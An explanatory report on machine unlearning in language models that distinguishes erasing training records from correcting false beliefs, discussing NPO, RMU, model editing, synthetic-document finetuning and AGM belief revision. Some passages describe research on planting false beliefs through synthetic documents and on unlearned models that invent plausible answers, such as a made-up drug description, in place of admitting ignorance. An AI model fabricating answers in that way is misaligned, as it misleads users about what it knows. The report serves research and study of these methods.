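# Whether forgetting facts and correcting beliefs need different machine unlearning goals

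## What machine unlearning is, and the two things it is asked to do

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that chosen data, knowledge or behaviour no longer affects it. Developers use it when they find that a model has learned something it should not have and they do not want to rebuild the model. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the requests fall roughly into two groups. Some people want the model to forget specific information, such as a home address or a passage from a copyrighted book. Others want the model to replace a falsehood it learned with the truth, and to act on the truth. Researchers have called both tasks unlearning, and have often used the same methods and tests for them.

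### Why there is no row to delete

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During training, a program feeds the model a passage and computes a loss, which is the sum of −log p over the passage, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The program then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves each weight a tiny step that way. Developers run this procedure, called gradient descent, over trillions of tokens.

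No part of a trained model corresponds to a given page of its training data. Training on one page changes a great many weights slightly, and the pages before and after it change the same weights. If a model can complete "her address is" with the right street, it does so using weights that it also uses for grammar, arithmetic and much else. A search engine, by contrast, keeps an index with separate entries, so its operator can delete one. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, compared data trained into a model to a cheesecake that someone has already eaten, which the owner cannot simply get back.

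The obvious remedy is to train a new model from scratch on everything except the unwanted data. This guarantees that the new model learns nothing from that data, but Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge it prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights. An older scheme, SISA, splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Lizzo and Heck consider it rarely practical for language models because the developer must adopt it before training begins and pay for much more storage. Liu suggested a cheaper compromise, where a provider collects deletion requests and honours them together at its next scheduled retraining.

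Even then somebody has to find the data. Liu's example was locating every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens.

### How the word spread

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* gave three reasons for wanting a system to forget. The first was privacy. The second was security, because an attacker can make a malware detector miss malware by adding manipulated samples to its training data, and the operator then needs to reverse their effects. The third was usefulness. One of Cao and Yang's lab colleagues lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the colleague's phone kept delivering news about the show even after he deleted the search from his history.

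Their technique was to rewrite a learning algorithm so that it depended on the training data only through a few sums. For example, a simple spam filter uses counts of how many spam messages contain each word. To forget one message, the operator subtracts it from the counts. On Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, forgetting a sample this way took under a second, while retraining took more than a day. A large neural network does not reduce to a few sums, so the technique did not carry over to today's language models.

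Cao and Yang called unlearning complete to the extent that the changed system gives the same predictions as one retrained without the data. They noted that unlearning can be complete even if both systems give the same wrong answer. This hardly mattered for their malware detectors, because they assumed that the operator had identified the doctored samples and that the remaining data would train the detectors correctly. It matters much more when a falsehood appears on training pages that nobody has identified.

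Most early research followed privacy law, in particular the European "right to be forgotten". *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) lists later uses of the term "unlearning", including forgetting copyrighted books and artistic styles, undoing the effects of poisoned training data, and removing knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel and colleagues, 2024) named the task of repairing models damaged by manipulated or incorrect data when the developer may have found only some of it. *OFFSIDE* (2025) is a benchmark for unlearning misinformation in models that handle images as well as text. One of its tests trains the model on replacement facts after unlearning.

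In 2024, Liu divided the motives for unlearning into two categories. One was access revocation, where someone withdraws data that was in a sense only borrowed. The other was model correction, where the developer wants to fix a model trained on something undesirable. He thought formal guarantees mattered less for correction, since the law rarely requires it.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would restrict "machine unlearning" to removing the influence of a precisely specified set of examples, and use other names for everything else. Triantafillou and colleagues call that task "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned about it from examples that nobody specified. This report uses "machine unlearning" as the umbrella term and calls the first task record erasure and the second concept removal. Belief correction, a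 further goal, means replacing a false or distorted understanding with a right one, including its effects on reasoning and decisions.

### An address and an additive

Two invented cases make the difference concrete.

In the first case, a program collecting training text copied a village choir's contact page, including one singer's home address. She is a private person, and the address appears nowhere else online. A chatbot trained on that text now gives it to anyone who asks where she lives. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a benchmark built around 200 made-up authors, uses a similar motivating example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article.

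The second case concerns a harmless food additive. A long-running rumour that it causes kidney disease appears on many pages, including news stories, parenting forums and recipe sites, and the model learned the rumour. The model warns users against the additive when they ask about it. It also leaves out foods containing the additive when users ask for a weekly meal plan without mentioning it.

### What the methods do

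Nearly all the methods finetune the finished model, which means training it a little further. They take a forget set, which contains the examples the method is meant to remove. Most also take a retain set, which is all or a sample of the training data whose effects should stay. The forget set is one page for the singer and, for the additive, whichever of the rumour's pages somebody has found.

Gradient ascent reverses training by moving the weights to make the choir page less probable. The process has no natural stopping point, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed that, in a simple classifier, an example the model has already unlearned keeps moving the weights roughly as much as before. In their experiments on language models, general performance soon collapsed and the outputs became gibberish.

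Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), makes the push fade. Let r be the probability that the current model gives a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant that the developer chooses. Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, the multiplier is 1, and the two methods take the same step. With β set to 1, once the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, the multiplier is about 0.02. As β shrinks towards zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues reported the first reasonable results on forgetting half of the TOFU data, when earlier methods struggled with a tenth. That was in 2024, and NPO has since become a standard point of comparison.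 It was among the twelve methods that Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran on models of up to 32 billion weights. (This is Peter Triantafillou; the paper on untraining is by Eleni Triantafillou and others.)

Other methods also use the retain set to limit what the model loses. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. KL minimisation, as *Replay What Matters* (2026) defines it, combines gradient ascent with a penalty that grows as the model's predictions on retained text drift from those of the original model. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. RMU, a method common in work on dangerous knowledge, pushes the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) towards a fixed random direction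 on forget-set text and holds them in place on retained text. All of these methods protect only what the retain set covers. If it contains nothing about other food additives, the procedure does nothing to preserve the model's knowledge of them.

A developer can also train the model to refuse. The simplest version finetunes it to answer "I don't know" to questions about the singer. A variant uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, here with the refusal marked as better than the address. Refusal is the clearest case of suppression, in which the model stops saying something that its weights still store. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) states that refusal alone does not show that the information has been removed. Putting an instruction in the hidden prompt that accompanies every conversation would take even less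 work. Liu pointed out that, for an obscure person's address, the developer would have to describe the address accurately in the prompt and might leak it by doing so.

Unlike these methods, model editing can put something true in place of what it removes. It changes a trained model's answer to a factual question, often by altering a small group of weights that researchers have linked to the fact. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate it with an edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. A good edit should also change the answer when the question is reworded, and should leave unrelated facts alone. For the additive, the edit would replace "causes kidney disease" with "is harmless".

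The last family finetunes the model on corrective documents. The most developed version is synthetic document finetuning, which Slocum, Minder and colleagues describe in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the desired claim is true, with background and consequences. A language model then lists types of document (textbooks, news articles, academic papers), generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them, and criticises and revises the drafts. The researchers finetuned a 70-billion-weight model on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They included the web pages because without them the model tended to bring up the new claim in unrelated conversations. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per fact and a single pass through them.

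Both of those projects planted falsehoods to test how firmly they would take hold, but a developer could use the same method to teach a true claim, such as that the additive is safe. Some evidence suggests that corrective material can do more than deletion. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports an experiment on training data that included harmful medical answers, which can make a model misbehave well outside medicine. Rewriting a selected quarter of the harmful answers as good ones reduced that wider misbehaviour more than deleting the same answers did. This result concerns conduct more than factual belief, so it is only suggestive for the additive case.

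Many of these methods use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which reduces the computing resources finetuning needs. LoRA freezes the original weights and, for each large table of them, trains two thin tables whose product it adds to the original. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, that can mean training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA determines only how an update changes the weights, so it can be used either to erase or to correct.

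### Two ways to look for what is left

A membership inference test estimates whether a given example was in a model's training data. A common sign is an unusually low loss on that example. If the model assigns the singer's real address a far higher probability than a dozen invented addresses in the same village, it was very likely trained on the choir's page.

A linear probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations instead of its outputs. Researchers collect the activations the model produces on statements known to be true and on statements known to be false, and fit a weighted sum with a threshold that separates the two groups. They can then run the probe on "this additive causes kidney disease" and see whether it classifies the claim as true or false. Slocum and colleagues used probes this way to check whether the activations for planted claims resembled those for the model's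 other knowledge.

### What "done" would mean

For the singer, the natural target is the model the developer would have had if the program had skipped the choir's page. Such a target, real or hypothetical, is called a reference model. This one might suggest that she lives near the choir, but it would not have learned her street. It might also make up an address, as language models sometimes do. By Cao and Yang's standard, an unlearned model that behaved the same way would count as a success.

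The additive rumour is harder to deal with. If the developer retrains without the pages it has found, the new model may still learn the rumour from pages it missed. Even if the developer found them all, the new model may have nothing in the rumour's place and could answer wrongly when someone asks. A worried parent who has read that the additive causes kidney disease would probably be helped most by a model that can identify the claim as a false rumour, which means keeping some of the content that erasure would remove. The meal plans also have to change, including those for users who never mention the additive.

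The additive case may be the same problem as the address case, but with a longer and less complete forget set. If so, better methods and more thorough searching would bring both under one definition of success. Or correcting a belief may need a different reference model and different tests, so that a method could succeed fully at one task and fail at the other.

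## What it means to forget a record

Researchers have given record erasure, the goal in the singer's case, a precise definition.

### Matching a model that never saw the page

Let D be the training data, F the forget set, and R the retain set, which here means everything in D except F. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Train(R) therefore stands for the distribution of models that training on R can produce. An erasure procedure takes F and a model trained on D, and returns a changed model. Yoon and colleagues call the erasure exact if, for every D and every F, the changed model has the distribution Train(R).

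Large models rarely allow exact erasure, so researchers usually settle for something close to it. The best-known version borrows from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. It requires that, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[erased model is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ,

and that the inequality also holds with the two models exchanged. S can stand for any property a tester might check, such as "gives the singer's street when asked". The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The number δ, normally tiny, is an extra allowance for rare cases that break this limit.

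Suppose ε is 0.1, so e^ε is about 1.105, and δ is zero. If 2% of retrained models would give the singer's address, through a lucky guess or hints on other pages, an erased model must give it with a probability between 1.81% and 2.21%. A tester who received an erased or a retrained model on a coin flip could tell which it was at most 52.5% of the time, even with full access to the weights. Raising δ to 0.00001 would permit a procedure that returned the original model once in 100,000 runs.

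Because the definition compares distributions, inspecting a single model cannot confirm that the definition is met. Yoon and colleagues also accept other measures of distance, such as differences in how the models answer a chosen set of prompts, as long as the comparison is with retraining.

### Which records leave a mark

How much erasure should change depends on how much the record mattered. Feldman's memorisation score, from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), measures this for a single example. If example i consists of an input x_i and a correct output y_i, its score is

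Pr[f(x_i) = y_i] for models f trained on D, minus Pr[f(x_i) = y_i] for models f trained on D without example i.

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Feldman defined the score for classifiers, and others later extended the idea to language models.

Suppose the model completes the singer's address with probability 0.95 when its training data includes the choir's page, and 0.02 when it does not. The page's score is the difference, 0.93. An untouched model would satisfy the (ε, 0) definition only if ε were at least log(0.95/0.02), or about 3.9, so erasure must change this prediction substantially. Now suppose another page states that Paris is the capital of France. The model gets this right with probability 0.99 whether or not it trained on that page, so the score is zero. After a request to erase the page, the model should still say Paris. A tester who expected it to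 fail on everything in the forget set would wrongly count that answer as a failure to erase.

An example can also affect the model's answers to other questions. Its cross-influence on example j is the same difference, measured on j. Suppose the choir's page helps the model answer which village the singer lives in, and a separate concert listing is also relevant to that question. If the model answers correctly with probability 0.90 after training on the page and 0.60 without it, the cross-influence is 0.30. Erasing the page should lower the probability to 0.60, but not below it.

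According to Triantafillou and colleagues, the effect of erasure should depend on the forget set's memorisation and cross-influence scores. If both are low, the model should not change. If memorisation is high but cross-influence is low, the model should lose only those examples. If both are high, it should also get worse at other things. For a model trained with differential privacy, which caps each example's effect, doing nothing already satisfies the definition for one record. The cap loosens as requests accumulate. At ε = 0.1 per record, the standard bound for 50 records is ε = 5, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 148.

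High scores are common. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang estimated that about 32% of the examples in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, score 0.3 or more. Feldman attributes this to rare and atypical examples, which a model has to memorise because it has too little other data to predict them from. Measuring the score directly, with a standard error of 0.1, takes on the order of 100 training runs for each example. Feldman and Zhang avoided this by training on random subsets instead, but the developer of a large chatbot would usually have to guess the score.

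The scores also do not add up across copies. Suppose the singer's address appears on three websites. Leaving out any one page lowers the probability of a correct completion from 0.95 to 0.94, so each page scores 0.01. Leaving out all three lowers it to 0.02, so together they score 0.93. If the forget set contains only the choir's page, the erasure succeeds by the definition even though the model can still produce the address.

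*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured what a model loses when one document is left out of its training data. The researchers invented 120 professors and wrote about them in five documents, each in a different style. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear nowhere else. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all five documents, and a reference model on all but the first. They scored answers out of 100 by overlap with the right answer. On questions about the shared professors, the original model scored 98.6 and the reference model 98.3. On questions about professors found only in the first document, the original scored 83.8 and the reference model 5.2.

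None of the nine unlearning methods that Jeung and colleagues tested came close to that pattern. Every method left too many of the target facts in place, with scores on them staying between 24.3 and 55.1. Every method also damaged the shared facts it should have preserved, and scores on those fell to between 33.5 and 74.0. The researchers stopped each method once it had done a set amount of damage to other knowledge, and stopping at a different point would have changed the balance between forgetting and retention.

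### Wording, information and influence

People who ask for erasure may want any of three things. A publisher may want the model to stop reproducing its sentences. A singer may want the model not to reveal where she lives, in any words. A data owner may want the model to gain nothing from data its developer had no right to use. Only the last is record erasure, though researchers often treat all three as the same.

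Exact wording matters most in copyright. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that United States law protects a particular paragraph but not the facts in it. A news publisher could therefore object to a model that recites its report of an earthquake, but not to one that gives the magnitude. In the DUSK experiment, most of the methods reduced overlap with the erased document's text but were much worse at removing its facts, so they would be little help to the singer.

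*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in NPO after using it on a tenth of the TOFU data, which includes the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa. When asked what language she usually writes in, the original model said that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO cut the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, and its overlap with the model's answer from 1.00 to 0.20. But the new answer, "She mainly writes in English," still named the same language.

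Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so when NPO lowers the probability of one answer, the probability of others must rise. The increase tends to go to answers that were already likely, many of which are paraphrases. They tracked this during training and found that likely paraphrases stayed probable under NPO while the probability of the target sentence fell. Their remedy is to sample answers to which the model assigns high probability and add them to the material to be forgotten. On an 8-billion-weight model, this raised a combined score for forgetting and usefulness from 0.63 to 0.64, compared with 0.65 for the retrained model.

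Triantafillou and colleagues question whether this is a failure of NPO. They read Li and colleagues as wanting concept removal, while NPO was given only particular sentences to forget. The single answer about English is not enough to show that NPO failed to forget those sentences, because a model never trained on Hsiao might guess the same. But Li and colleagues also compared NPO with a retrained model across the forget set, and a language model acting as judge rated NPO's answers as considerably closer to the originals. The writers in TOFU are fictional, so the retrained model could not have learned about them elsewhere. NPO therefore fell short of record erasure too.

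*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 unlearning methods and reports that they typically erase exact expressions but leave paraphrased or related information. Some of its tests require more than erasing a record. In one, a model that has forgotten who Prince Charles's son is should also fail to name Prince William's father. A model retrained without one page about the royal family would still answer easily, so failing the question would show that the model had lost the information, rather than only the influence of that page.

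Whether paraphrases survive can also depend on the order in which the model learned things. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied methods that use only the forget set, including gradient ascent and NPO, in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. Developers usually train language models in stages, and changing the order of the stages produces a different model. For linear regression, a far simpler kind of model, Yu and colleagues proved that gradient ascent makes this difference grow exponentially with the number of steps. Two models trained on the same data in different orders therefore cannot both end up matching the same retrained model.

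They then looked for the effect in language models of 1 to 14 billion weights. In one experiment they trained a model on two phrasings of the same harmful answers, in six different orders, and used gradient ascent against one phrasing. The other phrasing also faded in two of the orders but stayed in the other four. Someone who downloads a model without knowing its training history could not predict which would happen. The result does not cover methods that also train on the retain set, as many common methods do.

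Removing influence can also fail to remove information. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a particular phone number could still generate it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. A model might also infer a person's state of health by combining public details supplied by a user with what it learned about similar people. Neither case would count as a failure of record erasure, but the health inference could harm the person as much as a leaked record.

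### Abilities that came from the data

The opposite mismatch, where the information stops appearing but its influence remains, matters most when training data has taught the model a skill. Yoon and colleagues describe a company that trains its model, without permission, on step-by-step mathematical solutions written by another company's model. Several providers forbid this use of their models' output. The owner of the solutions later demands their removal.

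Suppose that training on the solutions raised the model's score on unfamiliar problems from 40% to 60% (the figures are invented). If the company then trained the model to refuse every problem in the disputed dataset, the model would appear to have forgotten those problems when tested on them. But it would still score 60% on unfamiliar problems, and the owner would still have the same complaint. A model retrained without the solutions would score about 40%, so a model that has had them erased should too.

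Yoon and colleagues call such a skill a derived capability. They accept that requiring a model to lose it is often uncomfortable, because users may value the skill. A method that deliberately preserves it may still be useful, but it does not count as machine unlearning under their definition. If the retrained model would have reached 60% anyway from other mathematics in the training data, the company may keep the skill. A fair test therefore needs new problems and a reference model.

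### Whether the word should mean only this

Yoon and colleagues would use the term "machine unlearning" only for erasing records. They sort most other work that goes by that name into five groups by its main aim, and acknowledge that the groups overlap.

| Aim | What the method does | What a retrained model might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Output suppression | Lowers the probability of chosen answers, as gradient ascent and NPO do | Still give similar answers some probability |
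| Obfuscation | Disturbs activations or pushes predictions towards randomness, as RMU does | Answer confidently from other pages |
| Editing | Replaces an answer with a chosen one | Give some other answer |
| Refusal | Trains the model to say "I don't know" | Answer in full or in part |
| Control at the time of use | Filters prompts or outputs and leaves the weights alone | Behave the same way without a filter |

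One reason to use the strict definition is that it makes clear what the model should forget. A request to forget Stephen King might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or reviews of the films. Someone has to choose, and the training data does not determine the choice. A list of documents specifies the target, although people still have to judge how closely a model must meet the definition.

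Many people would say it is enough for the model not to disclose the information. This is a strong argument for a chatbot that users can reach only through a company's website. The singer may never notice the difference between a model that lacks her address and one that reliably withholds it. Yoon and colleagues agree that non-disclosure is often sufficient when the aim is to control outputs. But they argue that information can resurface under unusual prompts or after further training, and that withholding it does not remove capabilities the model derived from it. The second point seems decisive for the mathematical solutions, because the complaint there was not about disclosure.

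Another objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model to check the result. Yoon and colleagues answer that the goal stays the same even if it is hard to reach. They suggest substitutes: repeating only the training stage that used the disputed data, running a smaller study, or using a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the data. These substitutes work best for data from a late stage of training. For one web page in trillions of tokens, a developer may have no good substitute. The address is still a fairly easy case, because a model that was never trained on the page could hardly produce it, but it is much harder to say what a model would be like without ten thousand pages of mathematics.

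The retrained model may also be something nobody wants. It might invent an address for the singer, or give the real one because another site published it. Yoon and colleagues treat both outcomes as outside the definition, which doesn't require the model to be accurate or to withhold the address. This keeps the definition consistent, but a developer can meet it in full and leave the person who made the request no better off. Yoon and colleagues would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors qualified each use and tied it to a stated guarantee.

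### Refuse, guess or admit ignorance

After a model has successfully erased the singer's address, someone may still ask for it. The model could decline to share it, make one up, or say that it does not know. Declining may suggest that the model still has the address, and making one up could send a stranger to someone else's home.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, argue that an honest unlearned model should forget effectively, stay useful and honest about what it retains, and acknowledge what it no longer knows. It should also repeat that acknowledgment when a user asks again. They count an invented answer as dishonest, even if it is plausible. In one of their examples, a model treated with RMU made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of severe cardiovascular risks.

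One study tested nine methods on questions about hazardous biology. A model treated with RMU declined to answer or expressed uncertainty on only 1.4% of the questions, and on 0.2% when it also had to maintain that position after a follow-up. Training the same model to say "I don't know" raised the first figure to 63% but the second to only 26%. A refusal-trained model without RMU often said it did not know but then did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material, so it still had the knowledge.

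Models unlearned with gradient-ascent methods seemed to do better on multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as option E, which they selected very often. Gu and colleagues replaced that option with "I like the weather in California", and the models selected it about as often. When the researchers shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random choice.

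Their own method, ReVa, takes a model that has already undergone unlearning and moves its activations on forget-set text towards those it shows when it declines for lack of knowledge. When ReVa was applied after a method called BLUR, the model refused or expressed uncertainty on 64% of the questions, and 63% persisted after the follow-up. These figures count "I won't say" and "I don't know" together, but the difference between them is what matters to the singer. The experiments also concern removing a dangerous subject, so the results may not apply to removing a single address.

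This kind of honesty goes beyond record erasure and can conflict with it. If a retrained model would guess at the singer's address, an erased model that always says "I don't know" doesn't match the retrained one. A special response to one person's name could even reveal that she had asked for deletion. The developer can avoid the conflict by training the model from the outset to admit ignorance about any private person it has no information on. Then both the retrained model and an erased model that matched it would say they don't know where the singer lives.

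## What it means to correct a belief

A definition of belief correction has to state what the model should believe afterwards and what else should change as a result, because a retrained model can't serve as the target the way it can for record erasure. Logicians have worked on how to specify such changes since the 1980s.

### Removing a claim and replacing it

The standard theory of belief change is AGM, named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes all of its own logical consequences. No real agent works out every consequence of its beliefs, so K is better understood as what the agent is committed to believing.

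Write Cn(X) for all the logical consequences of X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives three operations:

- Expansion adds a sentence p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations. With ¬p for "not p", it reads

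K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

To accept a claim, the agent first gives up the belief that it is false and then adds the claim.

Suppose the model in the additive case believes three things: the additive causes the disease; if it causes the disease, people should avoid it; and people should avoid it. Expanding these beliefs with "the additive does not cause the disease" would produce a contradiction, from which every sentence follows in classical logic. The causal claim therefore has to be removed before its negation is added.

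AGM's main method for contraction lists the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence, selects the best of them, and keeps what the selected subsets share. If we consider only sentences built from the causal claim and the advice, there are two such subsets. One keeps the advice, and the other drops it but keeps "people should avoid it if and only if it causes the disease", which followed from the original beliefs. If neither subset is better, only the conditional "if it causes the disease, people should avoid it" survives.

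| What contraction keeps | What follows after adding "the additive does not cause the disease" |
|---|---|
| People should avoid it | People should avoid it anyway |
| People should avoid it if and only if it causes the disease | People need not avoid it |
| If it causes the disease, people should avoid it | Nothing about whether to avoid it |

After any of these contractions, the model holds no belief either way about whether the additive causes the disease. Revision settles that question, but it settles the advice only in the first two rows. The advice in the first row is wrong, so a parent planning meals needs the revision in the second.

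Which row applies depends partly on why the model gave the advice. Some versions of the theory use a belief base, a list of the sentences an agent believes independently, and derive the agent's other beliefs from it. The advice disappears with the causal claim if it was only derived from that claim, but it can survive if the model also learned it separately, for instance from recipes that leave out the additive.

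The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob expects Smith to vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob now expects her not to. Before the correction, both would have given the same answers about what the party and Smith would do, so a model's answers to such questions may not be enough to predict what a correction will change.

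Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, describe contraction as the operation for an agent that needs to "unlearn" beliefs. Contraction targets a sentence and fails if the remaining beliefs imply it. This differs from record erasure, which targets a training example and allows the model to reach the same conclusion from other pages. A test in *ThinkEval* (2025) is closer to contraction because it counts a fact as deeply edited up to n steps only if the fact cannot be deduced from the retained knowledge in n steps or fewer.

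### Getting everything back

AGM also requires contraction to lose no more than necessary. The recovery postulate expresses this as

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

If an agent gives up a belief and later accepts it again, all the agent's original beliefs must return. For example, someone who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds it there seems to have her original beliefs again.

Recovery holds because contraction keeps conditionals that link the removed claim to other beliefs removed with it. Suppose the model also believed that the additive causes kidney disease within ten years. That belief implies the causal claim, so contraction must remove it too. But the contracted set keeps "if the additive causes kidney disease, it does so within ten years", so adding the causal claim back also restores the belief about ten years.

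Critics have found cases where Recovery seems wrong. In one, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had a child at all. A reliable source later confirms that she had a child. Recovery would restore the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel. In another case, someone gives up the belief that George is a criminal, and with it the belief that he is a mass murderer. If this person then learns that George is a shoplifter, and therefore a criminal, Recovery would require them to believe again that he is a mass murderer.

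Belief bases avoid the problem. In an example from the philosopher Isaac Levi, an agent believes that a coin was tossed and that it landed heads. Landing heads implies a toss, so giving up the belief that the coin was tossed means giving up both beliefs. If the base lists them separately, adding back the belief that the coin was tossed does not restore the belief that it landed heads.

Logicians have also tried to drop recovery while keeping logically closed belief sets. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2016) discusses one such rule, severe withdrawal, which keeps only beliefs that the agent would be less willing to give up than the one it is removing. An odd consequence is that, of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, there is at least one that the agent cannot give up without also losing the other, even if one is about a parked car and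 the other about Shakespeare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the search for a plausible alternative is still open.

An auditor checking an erasure would treat recovery as failure. Suppose the choir's page also gave the singer's phone number, and after the erasure the auditor finetunes the model on her street. If the model can then produce the number too, the number must have remained in the weights in some form, because a model that never saw the page couldn't produce it. A leftover link such as "if she lives on this street, her number is..." is part of what the developer was supposed to remove. Finetuning is only loosely parallel to logical expansion, but a method that satisfied recovery would still fail this audit.

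Recovery is not a good rule for belief correction either. The developer has rejected the parenting forums as a source on the additive, just as it rejected the novel as a source on Cleopatra. If a later trial found that the additive harms a few people with a rare condition, the model should learn that result without recovering everything the forums claimed.

### A wrong value, a wrong cause, a distorted frame

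Research on model editing usually represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*). An edit replaces the object, which works well when a single value is wrong. If the model dates the additive's introduction to 1962 instead of 1972, the edit only has to change the year.

A wrong causal account is harder to fit into that format. "The additive causes kidney disease" can be written as a triple, but replacing "kidney disease" with another disease would not correct it. The claim may also explain other facts the model has learned. Suppose surveys find more kidney disease among people who eat a lot of the additive, because doctors put kidney patients on low-salt foods that contain it. If an edit only changed "causes kidney disease" to "is harmless", the model would have no explanation for the surveys and might infer the false claim from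 them again. A full correction would reverse the direction of cause and change the model's prediction of what happens when people stop eating the additive.

A model can frame a topic misleadingly without saying anything false. It might tell users that an additive is synthetic, that its manufacturer once paid a fine for pollution, and that rats given enormous doses became ill. It might leave out dozens of human trials that found no harm, although it can describe them when asked. Each fact it states is correct, so a method that edits individual facts has nothing to replace. The distortion comes from which facts the model selects and how much weight it gives them.

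Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, distinguish how certain an agent is of a belief from how central the belief is, meaning how much else would have to change if it were false. The most central beliefs help determine what counts as evidence. An assumption that synthetic ingredients are dangerous until proven safe would be fairly central, because it could affect how a model interprets every study of the additive and what it tells users about other ingredients.

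Correcting even one wrong fact can require changing others. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), an edit changes Alice's father to Carol, but the model still gives her mother as Rose, the previous father's spouse. The proposed remedy applies the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse. It queries the model for Carol's spouse, gets the answer Mary, and edits Alice's father and mother together. But the rule is wrong for many families, and many other consequences of a changed fact are also only probable.

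### What else should change with a fact

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that model editing is a form of belief revision and inherits the unsolved problems of belief revision. It lists twelve challenges, several of which concern how anyone could know what an edited model should believe.

One problem is that what an agent should learn from evidence depends on its background beliefs. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects remain unseen. If every raven so far was black and only one object is left, finding that it is a green apple proves the claim. If billions are left, the apple is very weak evidence. Two rational agents with different beliefs about how many remain can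 therefore draw different conclusions from the same observation. Similarly, a model that considers industry-funded trials unreliable might reasonably learn little from one that clears the additive. A tester needs to know the model's other beliefs to judge whether its response is a mistake, and Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing work that had taken these into account.

The problem of many possible worlds arises because a new fact often fits several situations. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. An edit can specify that they are compatriots, but nobody knows what probability the model should then assign to Obama being American. Denials often cause this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there are many other possible addresses. If the additive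 does not cause the disease, something else must explain the cases that people blamed on it.

Edits also lack context. A typical dataset pairs a prompt, "The Space Needle is in", with a new answer, "London", but includes no source, evidence, or earlier conversation. A person who heard this claim would ask who said so and whether they were joking. Without that information, there is no way to tell whether the model should accept the edit as a correction or resist it as a falsehood.

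It is also unclear whether a language model is more like an agent that aims at the truth or more like a database. An agent should adjust its other beliefs to fit a new one, while a database stores what people put into it, and those people are responsible for any inconsistency. Hase and colleagues think neither description fits completely. Finetuning on human ratings rewards truthful and consistent answers to some extent, which gives a model a purpose beyond storage, but nobody knows how strong this effect is.

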